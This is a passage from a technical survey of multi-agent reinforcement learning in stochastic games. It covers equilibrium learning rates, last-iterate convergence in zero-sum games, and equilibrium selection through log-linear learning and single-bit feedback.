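$$\frac{1}{\eta_h}+\frac{T\sum_{\ell<h}\eta_\ell}{\eta_h}+\eta_h+\eta_h\,\eta_H^2\,T.$$

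The first term is the usual loss from learning slowly. The second comes from the changing weights, and it is small if the earlier steps move much more slowly than step $h$. The last two come from errors in the forecast. With the step sizes above, every term is at most of order $T^{1-3/(3H+1)}$. Dividing by $T$ shows that the record of play is a CCE up to an error of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$.

Halving this error takes about five times as many episodes in a game with two steps and about 1,300 times as many in a game with ten. The constants are also large. With two players, two actions each and ten steps, the bound does not rule out the worst possible outcome until about $10^{36}$ episodes, even with the best choice of $\eta_0$. The method did better than the bound guarantees in tests on four simple games, where the players' possible gain from deviating fell over 1,000 episodes.

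The bound assumes full feedback, which is a lot of information for a player that is supposed to learn independently. A second version uses only the states a player visits and its own actions and payoffs. The players hold their policies fixed for blocks of episodes while they estimate their Q-values, and they play every action with at least a minimum probability. This version requires that play reach every state with at least some fixed probability whenever the players keep to those minimums.

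In a discounted game, the players can ignore everything after a certain round. For an accuracy of 0.1 and payoffs between 0 and 1, they need to consider 6 rounds when the discount factor is 1/2 and 51 when it is 0.9. The number of episodes is roughly a large constant divided by the accuracy, with the result raised to a power close to the number of rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so the number of episodes is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

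Yorulmaz and colleagues adapt Foster and colleagues' proof to show that a polynomial number cannot be achieved, assuming that the hardest PPAD problems take exponential time. They repeat an $n$-action game for about $\log n$ rounds. This is long enough for a deviator to predict the other player when the list of policies has polynomial length, but short enough that discounting reduces the last round's payoffs only by a power of $n$, so a polynomially small error still matters. The upper and lower bounds do not match exactly, so the true value is unknown.

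### A weaker equilibrium that standard methods reach

D'Andrea and Light ask instead what standard reinforcement learning methods do achieve in general-sum games, and they define an equilibrium that matches the answer. In a Markov Bayes CCE, a mediator draws a profile of stationary policies, then draws a state with probability equal to how often that profile visits it. The players see the state but not the profile, and the mediator draws each player's recommended action from the profile. Before hearing its recommendation, a player may choose a fixed action for the current round. From the next state on, all players, including the one who deviated, follow the drawn profile. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains from such a one-round deviation in any state that occurs.

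Their example is a game of public investment. Two players are in a bad state, which pays nothing, or a good state, which pays each of them 1 per round. Investing costs a player 1/2. From the bad state, play moves to the good one with probability 1/3 if one player invests and 2/3 if both do. Once in the good state, play stays there each round with probability 3/4 whatever the players do, so nobody invests while there. The discount factor is 4/5.

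If player 1 invests in the bad state with probability $x$ and player 2 with probability $y$, the bad state is worth

$$v=\frac{5x+20y}{6+4x+4y}$$

to player 1, and the good state is worth $2.5+v/2$. Investing raises the chance of reaching the good state by 1/3, so it is worth its cost if the good state is worth at least 1.875 more than the bad one, which means that $v$ is at most 1.25. This holds exactly when $y\le 1/2$. There are therefore three stationary Nash equilibria: either player invests every time while the other never does, or both invest half the time. Allowing a stationary CCE adds no new investment probabilities, because in this game the payoffs depend on each player's own probability and not on how the players' actions are correlated.

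Now suppose the mediator tosses a coin between two profiles. In one, player 1 invests with probability 2/3 and player 2 never does. In the other, they swap roles. Player 1's gains in the bad state are:

| Profile drawn | Gain from investing in this round | Gain from investing on every visit |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 invests with probability 2/3, player 2 never | 0.038 | 0.115 |
| Player 1 never invests, player 2 with probability 2/3 | −0.038 | −0.091 |
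| Average | 0 | 0.012 |

Investing in this round gains nothing on average, and not investing loses 0.038, so the coin toss is a Markov Bayes CCE. Each player invests a third of the time, which cannot happen in any stationary equilibrium. The last column shows how much weaker the new notion is. A player who could commit to investing on every visit would gain 0.012, but the definition does not count that deviation.

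If the distribution contains only one profile and play visits every state, the equilibrium is a stationary Nash equilibrium. If it contains several, a player who cannot gain by deviating for one round may still gain by deviating for longer, because committing for the future benefits the player more under one profile than under another.

Players reach this equilibrium if they use a no-regret method in each state and accurately estimate what each action is worth when everyone keeps to the current policies. The players' changing weights don't prevent this, because D'Andrea and Light measure regret only in the states that play visits. They prove convergence for an actor-critic method in which players observe one another's actions and learn continuously, provided that random play can reach every state from every other. They also prove it for a policy gradient method in which each player sees only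 the states, its own actions and its own payoffs, and holds its policy fixed during an episode. For the second method, the average gain from one-round deviations shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes at most about eight times as many episodes. Both guarantees apply to the long-run record of play, and the policies may keep changing forever.

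D'Andrea and Light prove a converse theorem. For every Markov Bayes CCE, they construct learners with both properties whose play approaches it, so a sharper prediction requires knowing more about the algorithm.

### How the guarantees fit with the hardness results

The methods differ in when players share random numbers and in the deviations they rule out.

| Method or target | Shared randomness | Deviations ruled out | Cost |
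|---|---|---|---|
| V-learning | After learning | Any other policy | Polynomial |
| SPoCMAR | During and after learning | Any other policy | Polynomial |
| Independent mirror descent (Yorulmaz and colleagues) | None | Any other policy | Exponential in the number of steps, quasi-polynomial with discounting |
| Independent policy gradient (D'Andrea and Light) | None | A fixed action in the current round | Polynomial |
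| Low regret for independent players (Foster and colleagues) | None | Any other policy | Not polynomial, if PPAD is hard |
| Stationary CCE (Daskalakis and colleagues) | In every round | Any other policy | Not polynomial, if PPAD is hard |

V-learning is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem because its output is not a short list of independent policies. Written as such a list, the output can have as many as $K^{KHS+1}$ entries after $K$ episodes. For a thousand episodes of a game with two states and two steps, that is $10^{12003}$, far too many for a deviator to tell apart within an episode. Yorulmaz and colleagues' method does produce a list of independent policies, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of steps, which in Foster and colleagues' hard games is as large as the number of actions.

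Standard methods can also reach an approximate stationary CCE in some games where the next state depends smoothly on the average of all players' actions, as traffic on a road network does. With $n$ players, each player shifts the transition probabilities by at most order $1/n$. A one-round deviation therefore hardly changes which states come next, so it matters little which profile the mediator drew. D'Andrea and Light prove that the average joint behaviour in each state is then a stationary CCE up to an error of order $1/n$, if the players' value estimates are accurate and play starts in every state with positive probability. The games in the hardness proofs have two players, one of whom can decide the next state alone, so this error bound is too large to be useful there.

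## In zero-sum games, does play itself converge or only its average?

In a one-shot zero-sum game, two players with low regret end up close to equilibrium on average, but the policies they use in a given round may be far from it. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that for a large family of low-regret rules, actual play does not converge to equilibrium.

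### Circling the equilibrium

Take the matching game of state 1 without the move to state 2 (usually called matching pennies). Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 pick action 1. The duality gap is $|x-\tfrac12|+|y-\tfrac12|$. Gradient steps spiral away from the even mix, as the section on policy gradient showed. Multiplicative weights, which is follow the regularised leader with an entropy bonus, does slightly better. In continuous time the players move according to

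$$\dot x = x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(1-2x).$$

Player 1 shifts towards whatever player 2 favours, and player 2 shifts away from whatever player 1 favours. Differentiating shows that the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant. This product is largest at the even mix, so players who start elsewhere can't reach it. From $x=y=\tfrac14$, both probabilities swing between 0.169 and 0.831 forever, and the duality gap never falls below 0.33.

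The average still converges. The logarithm of $y/(1-y)$ changes at rate $1-2x$, so the integral of $1-2x$ over time equals the total change in that logarithm, which is at most 3.2 on this orbit. After time $t$, the average of $x$ is therefore within $1.6/t$ of one half.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues extend this to all zero-sum games that have an equilibrium using every action. They track the players' accumulated payoffs instead of their policies. In those coordinates the motion preserves volume, and a quantity like the product above stays constant, so almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different regularisers. If every equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the players abandon those actions and circle among the rest. Play can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic. In all these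 cases each player's average regret falls as $1/t$, so a regret bound does not show whether play settles or cycles.

In discrete rounds with a fixed step size, each step overshoots a little, so play drifts to the edge of the policy space and fluctuates there, even when the equilibrium mixes all actions (*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, 2020).

### Averaged policies do not earn averaged payoffs

In a game with one state, the players could ignore the cycling and use their average policies. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent ...* that averaging fails in stochastic games because payoffs are not linear in a player's policy.

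In the two-state example, suppose each episode starts in state 1, and player 2 always picks action 1 in 62% of the episodes and always picks action 2 in the others. No stationary policy of player 1 then averages more than 0.877, the value of the game. If player 2 instead uses its average policy, picking action 1 with probability 0.62 on every visit, player 1 can earn 0.948 by always picking action 1. Player 1 earns more because a run of matches on action 1 repeatedly sends play to state 2, where player 1 earns nothing, and these runs are longer when player 2 repeats one action all episode.

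Replaying past episodes avoids this, but the players then have to store their old policies. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Harder Path* that nobody has a clear way to average policies represented by neural networks. If the current policies converge, the players don't need to store or average old ones.

### Optimism and regularisation

A gradient step in the matching game follows the tangent of a circle around the equilibrium and so ends outside it. An optimistic step corrects for this by predicting the next slope. Each player keeps a base policy $\hat x$ next to the policy $x$ that it plays. With $g_t$ for the slope of its payoff at the policies played in round $t$, it sets

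$$\hat x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}(\hat x_t + \eta g_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}(\hat x_{t+1} + \eta g_t).$$

The method uses the same slope twice, first as the update and then as a forecast of $g_{t+1}$. In the matching game with $\eta = 0.1$, the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 2% per round, whereas plain gradient steps increase it by about 2%. Motivated by the training of two competing neural networks, *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved the same contrast for a simple class of zero-sum problems whose variables are not constrained to be probabilities.

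The optimistic version of multiplicative weights also has current policies that converge when the equilibrium is unique, but the speed depends heavily on where the equilibrium lies. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, ran it for 1,500 rounds on two games with two actions per player. It did much worse when the equilibrium probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 than when they were even. A player with nearly all its probability on one action barely changes its policy when its accumulated payoffs change, so the correction has almost no effect. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the distance to equilibrium, measured by relative entropy, shrinks at a rate of about $e^{-1/\delta}$ per round, where $\delta$ is the smallest equilibrium probability. Ignoring constants, going from $\delta=0.5$ to $\delta=0.1$ makes convergence about 3,000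 times slower, and no better analysis can remove this dependence. So for any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the final policies are still far from equilibrium.

Regularisation adds a term to the payoffs that pulls play inwards. If each player in the matching game adds $-\tau(x-\tfrac12)$ to its slope, a gradient step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by

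$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2+4\eta^2},$$

which is below 1 when $\eta$ is less than about $\tau/2$. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\eta=0.01$, the players get closer by 0.08% per round. Here the pull happens to point at the equilibrium. In most games it doesn't, and play settles at a point whose duality gap is proportional to $\tau$. The players must therefore weaken the pull over time, and a weak pull also means slow progress. Unequal step sizes, which Daskalakis and colleagues use, need neither device but bring only the slow player near equilibrium.

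### Optimistic gradient steps in every state

Wei and colleagues run optimistic gradient steps in each state's auxiliary game. As in fictitious play with separate Q-functions, the values behind these games change slowly. After each step the players update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha_t\,\big(\rho_t(s) - V(s)\big),$$

where $\rho_t(s)$ is the payoff of the current policies in the auxiliary game at $s$. The step size $\alpha_t$ is the one from V-learning, with $2/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the episode length $H$.

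In a one-shot game, movement between rounds can push play away from equilibrium, but each step also brings a gain that grows with the distance moved, and for a small $\eta$ the gain is larger. Changes in the auxiliary games add new harmful terms. Wei and colleagues bound these by a weighted sum of earlier policy movements in all states, so the gains offset them too. This requires a very small step size. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem allows $\eta$ to be at most about $3\times10^{-8}$.

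Both players use the same update rule. If they know the gradients exactly, the squared distance between their policies and the set of equilibria falls as $1/T$ after $T$ steps. In games with one state, the same method converges exponentially fast. The constant in the convergence rate depends on the game and is large if policies far from equilibrium can have a small duality gap.

Players who see only their own payoffs must estimate the slopes. In each phase of play, they fix their policies, with a little random exploration mixed in, and average what each action earned. This works under the stronger of UCSG's two conditions, which bounds the expected time between any two states whatever stationary policies the players use. The two-state example fails this condition. The players must also agree on a phase length, which depends on the bound. Estimating the slopes to within $\varepsilon$ takes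 about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds per phase, and the duality gap after $t$ rounds in total is of order $t^{-1/8}$.

The method also finds a best response to an opponent whose policy is fixed. Such an opponent is equivalent to one with a single action in each state, with the payoffs and transitions averaged over the fixed policy. An opponent with one action trivially follows the same learning rule, so the convergence theorem applies.

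### Learning continuously from payoffs

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, removed the phases. In a one-shot game, the player estimates the loss of the action it took by dividing the loss it received by the action's probability plus a small number, which keeps rare actions from producing huge estimates. For entropy regularization, it adds $t^{-1/8}$ times the logarithm of each action's probability to that action's estimated loss, then updates by mirror descent. The coefficient $t^{-1/8}$ shrinks slowly and is still 0.18 after a million rounds. The duality gap of the current policies is of order $t^{-1/8}$ with high probability, simultaneously for all rounds, or $t^{-1/6}$ in expectation.

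With several states, each player runs this rule in the current state and adds a slowly updated estimate of the next state's value to its payoff. Under the same condition on travel times, the gap is of order $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any $\nu>0$ that the players choose in advance. A smaller $\nu$ improves the exponent but makes the rest of the bound larger, because it contains the longest travel time to the power $2+1/\nu$. The players don't need to know that time. Chen and colleagues' smoothed best-response method has a better exponent, $1/8$, but only for the expected gap of the final policies.

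In a game without any condition on travel times, some states may hardly ever come up, and the players have no way to learn good policies there. Cai and colleagues therefore define a weaker notion, path convergence. Let $Q_*$ be player 1's table of losses at equilibrium, so that player 1 minimises and player 2 maximises. Path convergence means that

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{x,y}\Big(x_t(s_t)^\top Q_*(s_t)\,y - x^\top Q_*(s_t)\,y_t(s_t)\Big)\to 0 .$$

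Each term is the duality gap in the players' current state, assuming everyone plays an equilibrium from the next state on. With a bonus for rarely visited states, the number of rounds in which this gap exceeds $u$ is at most of order $u^{-9}$. The average is then at most about $u+u^{-9}/T$, and taking $u=T^{-1/10}$ gives a rate of $T^{-1/10}$.

Path convergence implies that both players earn about the value of the game while they learn, and that in all but a vanishing share of rounds they play nearly optimally in the current state. It does not imply that the current policies form an approximate equilibrium, because a player who deviates might steer play into a state that the players never reached while learning, where the other player's policy can be arbitrarily bad.

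### Why good play slows down learning

The only lower bound that Cai and colleagues knew for one-shot games was of order $t^{-1/2}$, which is also the rate at which average policies can converge. They suspected that current policies might have to be slower. Fiegel and colleagues proved it with a small game. The entries are the probabilities that player 1 loses 1 to player 2:

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 |
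|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 1 | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Player 1 picks 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

Player 2 should mix evenly whatever $\varepsilon$ is. Player 1 should pick action 1 with probability 0.588 if $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 0.435 if $\varepsilon=-0.05$, so it has to find out which game it is in. But when player 2 mixes evenly, both of player 1's actions lose with probability 1/2 in either game, so player 1 learns nothing about which game it is in. If player 2 picks action 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, then $\varepsilon$ changes player 1's chance of losing by $2\delta\varepsilon$. Detecting this difference takes about $1/(\delta\varepsilon)^2$ rounds.

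How large $\delta$ may be depends on what the players have to guarantee:

- If only the average policies must be good, $\delta$ can stay near 1/2. Player 1 needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which gives a rate of $t^{-1/2}$.
- If the current gap must be small in expectation, player 2 can make a large deviation in a share $\varepsilon$ of the rounds. Only those rounds are informative, so player 1 needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds, and the rate is $t^{-1/3}$.
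- If the gap must be small in every round with high probability, $\delta$ itself has to be of order $\varepsilon$. Player 1 needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, and the rate is $t^{-1/4}$.

For a gap of 0.01, this means roughly ten thousand, a million and a hundred million rounds, ignoring constants.

Fiegel and colleagues reach the rate $t^{-1/3}$ by having both players explore together in about a $t^{-1/3}$ fraction of the rounds and use their best estimate so far in the others. After $t$ rounds they have explored about $t^{2/3}$ times, and the average policy from those rounds has an error of order $t^{-1/3}$. The players need one shared random number at the start to agree on when to explore.

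Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, achieved a last-iterate error of order $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability and without shared randomness. Their regulariser is the log barrier, $-\sum_a \log \pi(a)$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. Dividing a loss by a small probability produces a huge estimate, but a step under the log barrier scales with the square of that probability, so each step changes the probability by only a small fraction of its value. With an entropy pull, the corresponding bound holds only on average. The log barrier's pull has strength of order $t^{-1/4}$, and the steps are of order $t^{-3/4}$. Each round therefore shrinks the squared error by a factor of about $1-1/t$ and adds noise of order $t^{-3/2}$. These effects balance when the squared error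 is of order $t^{-1/2}$, which gives an error of order $t^{-1/4}$.

### What seeing the opponent's actions changes

If player 1 sees player 2's actions, it can estimate each entry of the table separately, and so detect $\varepsilon$ even when player 2 mixes evenly. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games ...* that the current policies can then converge at the rate $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability. This setting includes auctions where bidders learn the winning bid, and systems that choose two responses and ask a person which is better.

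Exploration remains a problem even with this information. Hait and colleagues give the following game, where the entries are player 1's losses:

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 | Player 2 picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 picks 2 | 1 | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ |
| Player 1 picks 3 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ | 0 |

To find out whether (3,3) is an equilibrium, the players need samples of (2,3) and (3,2), and both have a duality gap above 1. Exploring uniformly with a shrinking probability gives a convergence rate of only $t^{-1/4}$. Hait and colleagues instead solve the estimated game with a log barrier, which keeps every action in use but gives bad ones little probability. They re-solve it only about $\log t$ times in $t$ rounds.

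Their bound grows with the square of the number of actions $d$. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, reduced it to $\sqrt{d/t}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better. With ten actions per player, this cuts the rounds needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 1,000. The players learn with hidden policies but play a weighted average of them, giving less weight to rounds in which the hidden policies favour actions that the players seldom sample.

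### The same rate in stochastic games

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) raised the convergence rate for stochastic games to match that for one-shot games. The players have only payoff-based feedback and learn from one uninterrupted run. With high probability, the duality gap of their current policies is of order $t^{-1/4}$ in every round $t$ and from every starting state.

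The difficulty is estimating the values of the next states. Cai and colleagues use one estimate both to average out noise, which calls for fast updates, and to define the auxiliary games, which should change slowly. Zhang uses a fast moving average to track what the current policies earn and a separate, slow estimate to define the auxiliary games. The players correct the slow estimate by a limited amount, and only after play has visited every state since the last correction. Within each state they learn with a log barrier, which they weaken more slowly when the two estimates are far apart.

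The travel-time condition is still there. If $L$ is the limit on expected travel times, and the players have $A$ and $B$ actions, the bound is

$$\frac{(A+B)(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\,t^{1/4}},$$

up to constants and logarithms. The players don't need to know $L$. Suppose we change the two-state example, as before, so that play leaves state 1 with probability at least 0.1 in every round. Then $L=10$, and even without the constants the bound exceeds 2, the largest possible gap, for the first 90,000 rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, this initial period lasts about 280 million rounds. The exponent itself cannot improve for guarantees of this kind, because a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state.

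The table lists the rates without logarithmic factors. The last column gives the factor by which the number of rounds must grow to halve the error.

| Game | Players see | What converges | Rate | To halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Own payoffs | Average policies | $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 |
| One-shot | Own payoffs, shared random number | Current policies, in expectation (Fiegel and colleagues) | $t^{-1/3}$ | 8 |
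| One-shot | Own payoffs | Current policies, with high probability (Fiegel and colleagues) | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 |
| One-shot | Payoffs and both actions | Current policies, with high probability (Hait and colleagues; Zhang) | $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 |
| Stochastic, bounded travel times | Own payoffs, agreed phases | Final policies, with high probability (Wei and colleagues) | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 |
| Stochastic, bounded travel times | Own payoffs | Current policies, with high probability (Cai and colleagues) | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | More than 512 |
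| Stochastic, bounded travel times | Own payoffs | Current policies, with high probability (Zhang) | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 |
| Any discounted stochastic game | Own payoffs | Path convergence only (Cai and colleagues) | $t^{-1/10}$ | 1,024 |

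## Which equilibrium do the players reach when there are several?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the choice of equilibrium matters only if the opponent makes mistakes. Every equilibrium gives player 1 the value of the game, and the players don't need to agree on one. If player 1 uses its policy from one equilibrium and player 2 uses its policy from another, player 1 still guarantees itself the value and player 2 still holds it to that value, so the new pair is also an equilibrium. In Moon's example, player 1 can pick action 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 and earn the same.

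In other games, equilibria can have very different payoffs, and policies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. Suppose two players share a payoff of 3 if both pick action 1, 2 if both pick action 2, and 0 if they differ. Both (1,1) and (2,2) are equilibria. Under fictitious play, a player picks action 1 only if it believes the other will do so with probability above 0.4. If both start with a belief of 0.3, both pick action 2, their beliefs fall further, and they earn 2 in every round. The convergence theorems for shared payoffs allow this outcome because they guarantee only convergence to some equilibrium. The loss has no limit, since (2,2) would remain an equilibrium even if the payoff for (1,1) were 3,000.

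### Log-linear learning

Players can escape a poor equilibrium if they sometimes make mistakes and respond to what the others did last, instead of averaging over the whole past. Log-linear learning, which Marden and Shamma analysed for repeated games in 2012, does both. In each round, one randomly chosen player revises its action while the others repeat theirs. That player expects the others to keep repeating their actions and draws its own from a smoothed best response with temperature $\tau$.

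If $N$ players share the payoff $r$, the long-run probability of a joint action $a$ is

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{r(a')/\tau}}.$$

If two joint actions $a$ and $a'$ differ only in player $i$'s action, play moves from $a$ to $a'$ with probability $e^{r(a')/\tau}/(ND)$ and from $a'$ to $a$ with probability $e^{r(a)/\tau}/(ND)$. In both cases, $D$ is the sum of $e^{r/\tau}$ over all of player $i$'s actions. Under $\mu$, the two moves are equally frequent, so $\mu$ does not change.

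At a temperature of 0.2, the players in the example choose (1,1) in 99.3% of rounds in the long run, about 148 times as often as (2,2). But they may take a long time to leave (2,2). One player first has to pick action 1 by mistake, which happens about once in 22,000 rounds. The other player must then be the one to revise in the next round, which has probability 1/2, so leaving takes about 44,000 rounds on average. At a temperature of 0.1, the long-run share of (1,1) rises to 99.995%, but leaving (2,2) takes almost a billion rounds.

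The rule also depends on the players taking turns revising. If both revised in every round, then after (1,2) each would switch to the other's last action, and they would alternate between (1,2) and (2,1) for a long time.

In a one-shot game with a potential, the same formula holds with the potential in place of the shared payoff. The players then favour the equilibrium with the highest potential, which may not be the one with the highest payoffs for them. Suppose action 1 gives a player a payoff of 3 if both pick it and 0 otherwise, while action 2 gives a payoff of 2 whatever the other player does. The potential is 1 at (1,1), 2 at (2,2) and 0 elsewhere. At a temperature of 0.2, the players use (2,2) about 148 times as often as (1,1), although both would prefer (1,1).

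### Logit-Q: log-linear learning with changing states

With several states, the players can run log-linear learning in each state's auxiliary game, but the payoffs of these games change as the players learn. *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Unlu and Sayin, 2023) keeps the payoffs fixed during long episodes by freezing the Q-functions. After each episode, the players set the value of every state to either the average auxiliary payoff they received there or the payoff of the joint action they used most often there. They then recompute their Q-functions from these values.

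As the episodes grow longer, this procedure approaches the value iteration of a single decision-maker who controls every player's action, which is a contraction whose only fixed point is the highest value the team can achieve. If the players use average payoffs, the Q-functions end within $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$ of this fixed point, where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions. If they use the most frequent joint action, the error is zero, because the best joint action is the most frequent one at any temperature. The players must know the payoffs and transition probabilities and start each new episode at the same time.

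Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, do without the frozen episodes and without knowledge of the game. When play is in state $s$, the players do the following:

1. One randomly chosen player revises its action. It draws from the smoothed best response to the others' latest actions in $s$, with its current Q-values as payoffs. The others repeat their own latest actions in $s$.
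2. All players receive $r$, see the next state $s'$, and update the entry for the joint action $a$ they have just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta_c\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(s') - Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $v(s')$ is the current Q-value of the players' recorded play in $s'$, which is again either the average or the most frequent joint action. The step size $\beta_c$ shrinks slightly faster than $1/c$, where $c$ counts the uses of $a$ in $s$, so the Q-values change more slowly than the record.

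Log-linear learning follows the latest actions, not a running average, so the usual two-timescale theorems do not apply. For the proof, Donmez and colleagues divide time into stretches of growing length and compare actual play with imagined play in which the Q-values stay fixed within each stretch. The two become increasingly alike, so the record follows $\mu$ for the current Q-values.

If the players use averages, the payoff of their recorded play ends within

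$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\,\tau\ln|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the best the team can do. If they use the most frequent joint action, the recorded play reaches the best outcome exactly, though the players themselves keep making occasional mistakes. Donmez and colleagues simulated three players with two actions each in three states, with a discount factor of 0.6 and a temperature of 0.05. The bound for averages is then about 1.04, which is useless because they scaled the payoffs so that all values lay between 0 and 1. Over ten runs of a million rounds, however, the estimated values came close to the optimal ones. The theorem gives no rate, and the escape times in the small example suggest that convergence can be very slow at low temperatures.

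The method requires a lot of coordination. The players observe one another's actions, start from the same Q-values, use the same temperature and need some way to pick a single reviser in each round. In a second version, each player independently revises with probability $\delta$. This adds an error that vanishes as $\delta$ goes to zero, but a small $\delta$ means fewer revisions. In the simulation, players who started from different Q-values still came to agree.

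The guarantee also covers some games without a shared payoff, if one player alone controls the transitions and that player's stage payoff is a potential for the others. The players then approach the best outcome for the controlling player, which may not be best for the others.

### Choosing the best equilibrium with one bit of feedback

Log-linear learning cannot target the best equilibrium in the game with the safe action, because no player considers what the others earn. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026) let each player send the others one bit that depends on its own payoff. Their method applies to any finite stochastic game and runs in exploration phases, during which policies stay fixed.

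At the start of a phase, each player draws one of its deterministic stationary policies at random. It follows this policy, with occasional random actions, and estimates from its own observations both its payoff $U^i(\pi)$ and the payoff of a best response. If its payoff is within a tolerance $\epsilon_i$ of the best response, it signals "content" with probability

$$\xi^{\,w_i\,(C_i - g_i(U^i(\pi)))}.$$

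Otherwise it always signals "discontent". Here $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and $C_i$ is an upper limit on $g_i(U^i)$. The players want to maximise the welfare $W(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,g_i(U^i(\pi))$, where $w_i$ is a weight and $g_i$ is an increasing function. With $g_i(x)=x$ and equal weights, $W$ is the sum of payoffs, and with logarithms it favours a more even division.

The players randomise independently, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. With $C=\sum_i w_iC_i$,

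$$\Pr(\text{all content}\mid\pi)=\xi^{\,C-W(\pi)}$$

if $\pi$ is an equilibrium within the tolerances, and zero otherwise. All joint policies come up equally often, so the players jointly endorse the equilibrium with the highest welfare most often. Each player counts how often all were content when it used each of its own policies, and finally adopts the policy with the highest count.

In the game with the safe action, with $C_i=3$, equal weights and $\xi=0.1$, both players are always content at (1,1). At (2,2) each is content with probability 0.1, so both are content only 1% of the time. At the other two joint actions, the player who picked action 1 is never content. The players therefore settle on (1,1).

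Each player sees only its own policies, so if several mediocre equilibria use the same policy of player 1, their endorsements add up in player 1's count. $\xi$ must therefore be so small that the best equilibrium gets more endorsements than all others combined. With ten equilibria and a welfare gap of 0.1 between the best two, $\xi$ must be below $10^{-10}$. But such a small $\xi$ makes endorsements rare. If $C$ is 0.5 above the best equilibrium's welfare, the players endorse even this equilibrium less than once in 100,000 tries. There must also be a single best equilibrium, since the players might otherwise adopt policies from different best equilibria.

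The regret in this theorem is the welfare lost compared with always playing the best equilibrium. After $T$ rounds its expected value is at most

$$C_1 + C_2\ln T + C_3\,\rho\,T,$$

where $\rho$ is the rate of random actions within a phase. A variant in which players mix exploration with use of the current favourite has a bound of the same form. The logarithmic term is small for large $T$, but the last term is linear. It arises because the players judge policies while the others experiment, and may therefore prefer a slightly worse equilibrium. For three players, a discount factor of 0.8 and payoffs between 0 and 1, $C_3$ is 300 for the sum of payoffs. At the rate of 0.15 used in one simulation, the term allows a loss of 45 per round, although welfare cannot exceed 15.

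The main drawback is the search over all deterministic policies, and $C_2$ grows with the square of their number. In the simulations, three players had three actions in each of three states, which gives 19,683 joint policies. The players ran up to a million exploration phases of 200 or 250 rounds each, about 50 for every joint policy. The welfare of the most endorsed policies came close to the optimum. Five states instead of three would give 729 times as many joint policies.

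The players must also signal honestly. Kiremitci and colleagues note that a player who privately uses a smaller $\xi$ increases its own weight in the welfare function. Replacing $\xi$ by $\xi^2$ doubles that weight.

### Gradual adaptation changes which equilibrium players learn

How far players move towards newly learned Q-values can also change which equilibrium they reach, although this setting seems to affect only stability. In Arslan and Yüksel's decentralised Q-learning, a player who revises switches at once to a newly learned best response. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, players instead move the Q-values that guide their actions by a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance to the newly learned ones. Their policy changes only when the order of these values changes, which can take several phases.

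Martucci, Meylahn, Arslan and Yüksel study the effect in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two states, one after both players cooperated and one after at least one defected. Over a wide range of discount factors there are two equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In the other, both use a form of grim trigger, cooperating if both cooperated in the previous round and defecting otherwise.

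Suppose one player always defects and the other uses grim trigger. Each player's best response is to copy the other's policy, so whoever switches first decides the outcome. If players switch immediately, they reach each equilibrium with probability 1/2. If $\alpha$ is very small, each player's preference moves towards its new best response at a speed that depends on how much the player gains from that response.

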